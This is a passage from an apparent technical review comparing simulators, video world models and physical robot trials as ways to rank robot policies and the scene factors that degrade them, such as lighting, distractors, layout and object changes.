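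|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested | 0.40 |

In REALM, the order of the four changes from most to least harmful was the same in simulation as on the robot. In VLA-Arena, a new layout was the most harmful change for every policy in simulation, but an unfamiliar object was the most harmful on the robot. With reworded instructions, however, VLA-Arena's ranking of all five policies was the same in simulation as on the robot. Choosing a policy with that test would have worked well, but anyone using the simulator to decide which weakness to fix first would have chosen the wrong one.

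Differences in the size of the changes may explain some of this disagreement. The researchers matched the changes to images, layouts and instructions across simulators as well as they could, but used each simulator's own set of unfamiliar objects. VLA-Arena's objects may have been easier to handle. The researchers also altered REALM's layout test, which originally left the target object in place, so the good result for layout does not apply to the original version.

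The rescaling hides how much each change lowered the success rate. A policy with success rates of 60%, 58%, 56% and 50% gets the same scores (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1) as one with 60%, 48%, 36% and 0%. Each physical success rate also has a standard error of about 7 points, because it comes from only five attempts at each of nine tasks. Policies within 10 points of each other could easily rank in a different order if the tests were repeated.

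The researchers suggest that simulators that rank policies well also tend to rank factors well, but three simulators are too few to establish this. Their fine-tuning experiment, which trained the policies further on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM, gave a more mixed result. With 10 demonstrations per task, agreement with the physical robot improved on both policies and factors. With 20, agreement on policies was still reasonable, but agreement on factors was worse than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had adapted so closely to the simulated tasks that some changes, such as reworded instructions, no longer affected them as they would on the robot.

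Researchers still check more often whether simulators and physical robots agree on the ranking of policies than on the ranking of factors. PolaRiS, a newer simulator by Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), ranked general-purpose policies more accurately than earlier simulators did, in a comparison with 600 physical attempts. That result supports using PolaRiS to choose a policy, but using it to rank factors would need a separate check.

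### Policies trained only in simulation

The policies in REALM learned from physical demonstrations, so the simulator was new to them. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies entirely in a simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, and tested them on a two-armed robot in more than 10,000 physical trials.

The five tasks were pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. Each policy learned from 100 simulated demonstrations of its task. Some training sets had no variation between demonstrations, while others varied in one or more of five factors: background, lighting, distractors, camera position (by up to 1 cm) and table height (by up to 3 cm).

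On the robot, Jin and colleagues began with a plain white background and familiar objects, then changed one factor at a time. Adding up their trials over the five tasks gives these success rates, with 120 trials in the first column of results and 360 in each of the others:

| Varied in training | No physical change | New background | New lighting | Distractors | Changed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
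| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% | 29% |
| All five | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% | 41% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that varying spatial factors in training helps more than varying appearance. Varying the table height was the most useful single choice, but most of its benefit appeared in the unchanged physical scene, where success rose from 12% to 42%. It seems to have helped the policies work on a real robot at all, perhaps because small errors in the simulated geometry mattered less. This benefit is different from coping with changes to the scene, such as a new tablecloth.

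Distractors did the most harm to the policies trained with all five factors, halving their success rate, and lighting did the least. But this order depends on the training. After training with varied distractors, the policies did only 2 or 3 points worse with a new background than with distractors.

Jin and colleagues also tested the policies in simulated scenes with unfamiliar conditions. They compared ten training sets: the seven in the table and three that varied table height, camera position and one other factor. Averaged over the five tasks, simulated and physical success put the ten training sets in exactly the same order, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. (For the bell task, the appendix lists lower physical scores for three of the sets, but those rows are identical to the bottle task's and are probably a copying error.)

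The simulator was an excellent guide to which training set to use, but it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on individual tasks. The policies trained with all five factors stacked the bowls in 65% of simulated trials and 63% of physical ones, but hit the block with the hammer in 49% of simulated trials and only 12% of physical ones.

This agreement doesn't show whether the simulator ranks the test factors correctly, because the simulated scores combine several kinds of change. The two tests also varied different factors. The simulated scenes varied the camera position and table height, while the physical ones varied the objects.

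The training method mattered about as much as variety in the simulator. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised average success on physical robots from 6% to 33%. In the main experiment, where the policies only copied demonstrations, varying all five factors raised it from 7% to 38%.

### Editing a photograph of a real scene

A learned video model lets researchers test an edited scene without building it in a simulator. The model takes an image and the robot's next movements, and predicts what the cameras will show. The policy then chooses the next movements based on the predicted images, and the cycle repeats.

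In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed one factor of a real scene. They started with a photograph from the camera above a two-armed robot. An image-editing model added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. Another model produced matching views for the other three cameras, and the policy then acted in the predicted video for eight seconds. People judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects and ran the policy on the robot.

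For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and the new object the most. The predictions broadly matched the physical tests, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, although the predicted success rates were too low.

Four factors provide few data points for a correlation. If the calculation used only those four, a correlation of at least 0.86, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 14% of the time. An MMRV of 0.06 means that the model ranked at least one pair of factors in the wrong order. If only one pair of the four factors was reversed, their results on the robot would have to differ by 12 points to produce that MMRV.

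The videos can also suggest why a policy fails. When the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy often reached for a familiar banana that was still on the table. This resembles a test in which the instruction conflicts with the policy's habit.

The edit itself may introduce errors. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes a similar test in which the image editor was told to add distractors without moving or changing anything else, but an editor may not follow such instructions exactly. Choromanski and colleagues also ran their policies from unedited photographs, which tests the video model but not the image editor. The sham edit described earlier would test both.

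Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, found that video models did much worse on small changes near the point where a policy starts to fail. They used a conventional simulator as the reference instead of a robot. For each test, they changed only an object's position, angle or size and looked for two neighbouring settings between which a policy's success rate fell by at least 30 points. They found 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and ran the same policies on both settings in seven video models.

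| Factor | Pairs in the right order, best video model | Pairs in the right order, simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 69% | 100% |
| Angle | 59% | 95% |
| Size | 76% | 100% |

A different model was best for each factor. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20° lowered a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

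The results also show how far agreement on policies and agreement on factors can diverge. The model whose success rates best tracked the differences between policies (a correlation of 0.60) got the direction right for only 31% of the changes in angle and 29% of those in size. For size, this was the lowest score of the seven. (Ties count as wrong, so guessing would score below 50%.)

In 95% of the comparisons, the video models predicted too small a difference between the two settings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models make policies look less sensitive to scene changes than they are. Another explanation is that some models misplace the point at which a policy starts to fail. If a policy starts to fail at 70° in the simulator and at 90° in the video model, a test at 60° and 80° will show no drop in the video model, even though performance there drops just as steeply from 90°. Running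 the video models over the full range of angles would distinguish between these explanations.

### Physical apartments and richer houses

For navigation, the closest equivalent to these paired tests is RoboTHOR. Deitke and colleagues built physical copies of some of its simulated apartments, with the same walls and furniture, and found that agents trained in simulation did considerably worse in the copies. The layout could not explain the drop because it was the same in both. But moving from simulation to a robot changes the images, the camera and the robot's movements together, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the drop.

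Sedlacek and colleagues isolated the effect of the images by replaying one robot movement in reality and in REALM. They then compared which parts of the image a policy weighted most heavily. Averaged over about 280 frames, the two patterns of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means they are proportional. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated scenes. The weights are never negative, so even quite different patterns can score highly. For example, weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four areas have a similarity of 0.82 to weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

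Jin and colleagues instead varied the realism of the images used in training. Success on physical robots rose when they turned on ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light, but more detailed ray tracing added little. Realistic physics helped less than realistic images, even though the unrealistic physics had almost no friction and only about 0.5% of normal gravity. The policies learned by copying demonstrations, so they may have needed only to see movements that would also work in reality.

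Training on realistic scenes can also work better than training on a much larger number of simple ones. Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset*, trained object-goal navigation agents on 122 houses that people had modelled on real interiors. In scans of real buildings, these agents did better than agents trained on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. They also found that the benefit of adding training houses soon levelled off, so more ProcTHOR houses would probably not have closed the gap.

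The comparison does not show which aspect of realism helped. The full collection of hand-designed houses has 18,656 object models, compared with ProcTHOR's 1,633 assets. The floor plans, furniture placement and surface appearance also differ. To separate some of these factors, researchers could furnish each set of floor plans with each set of objects and train agents on each of the four combinations.
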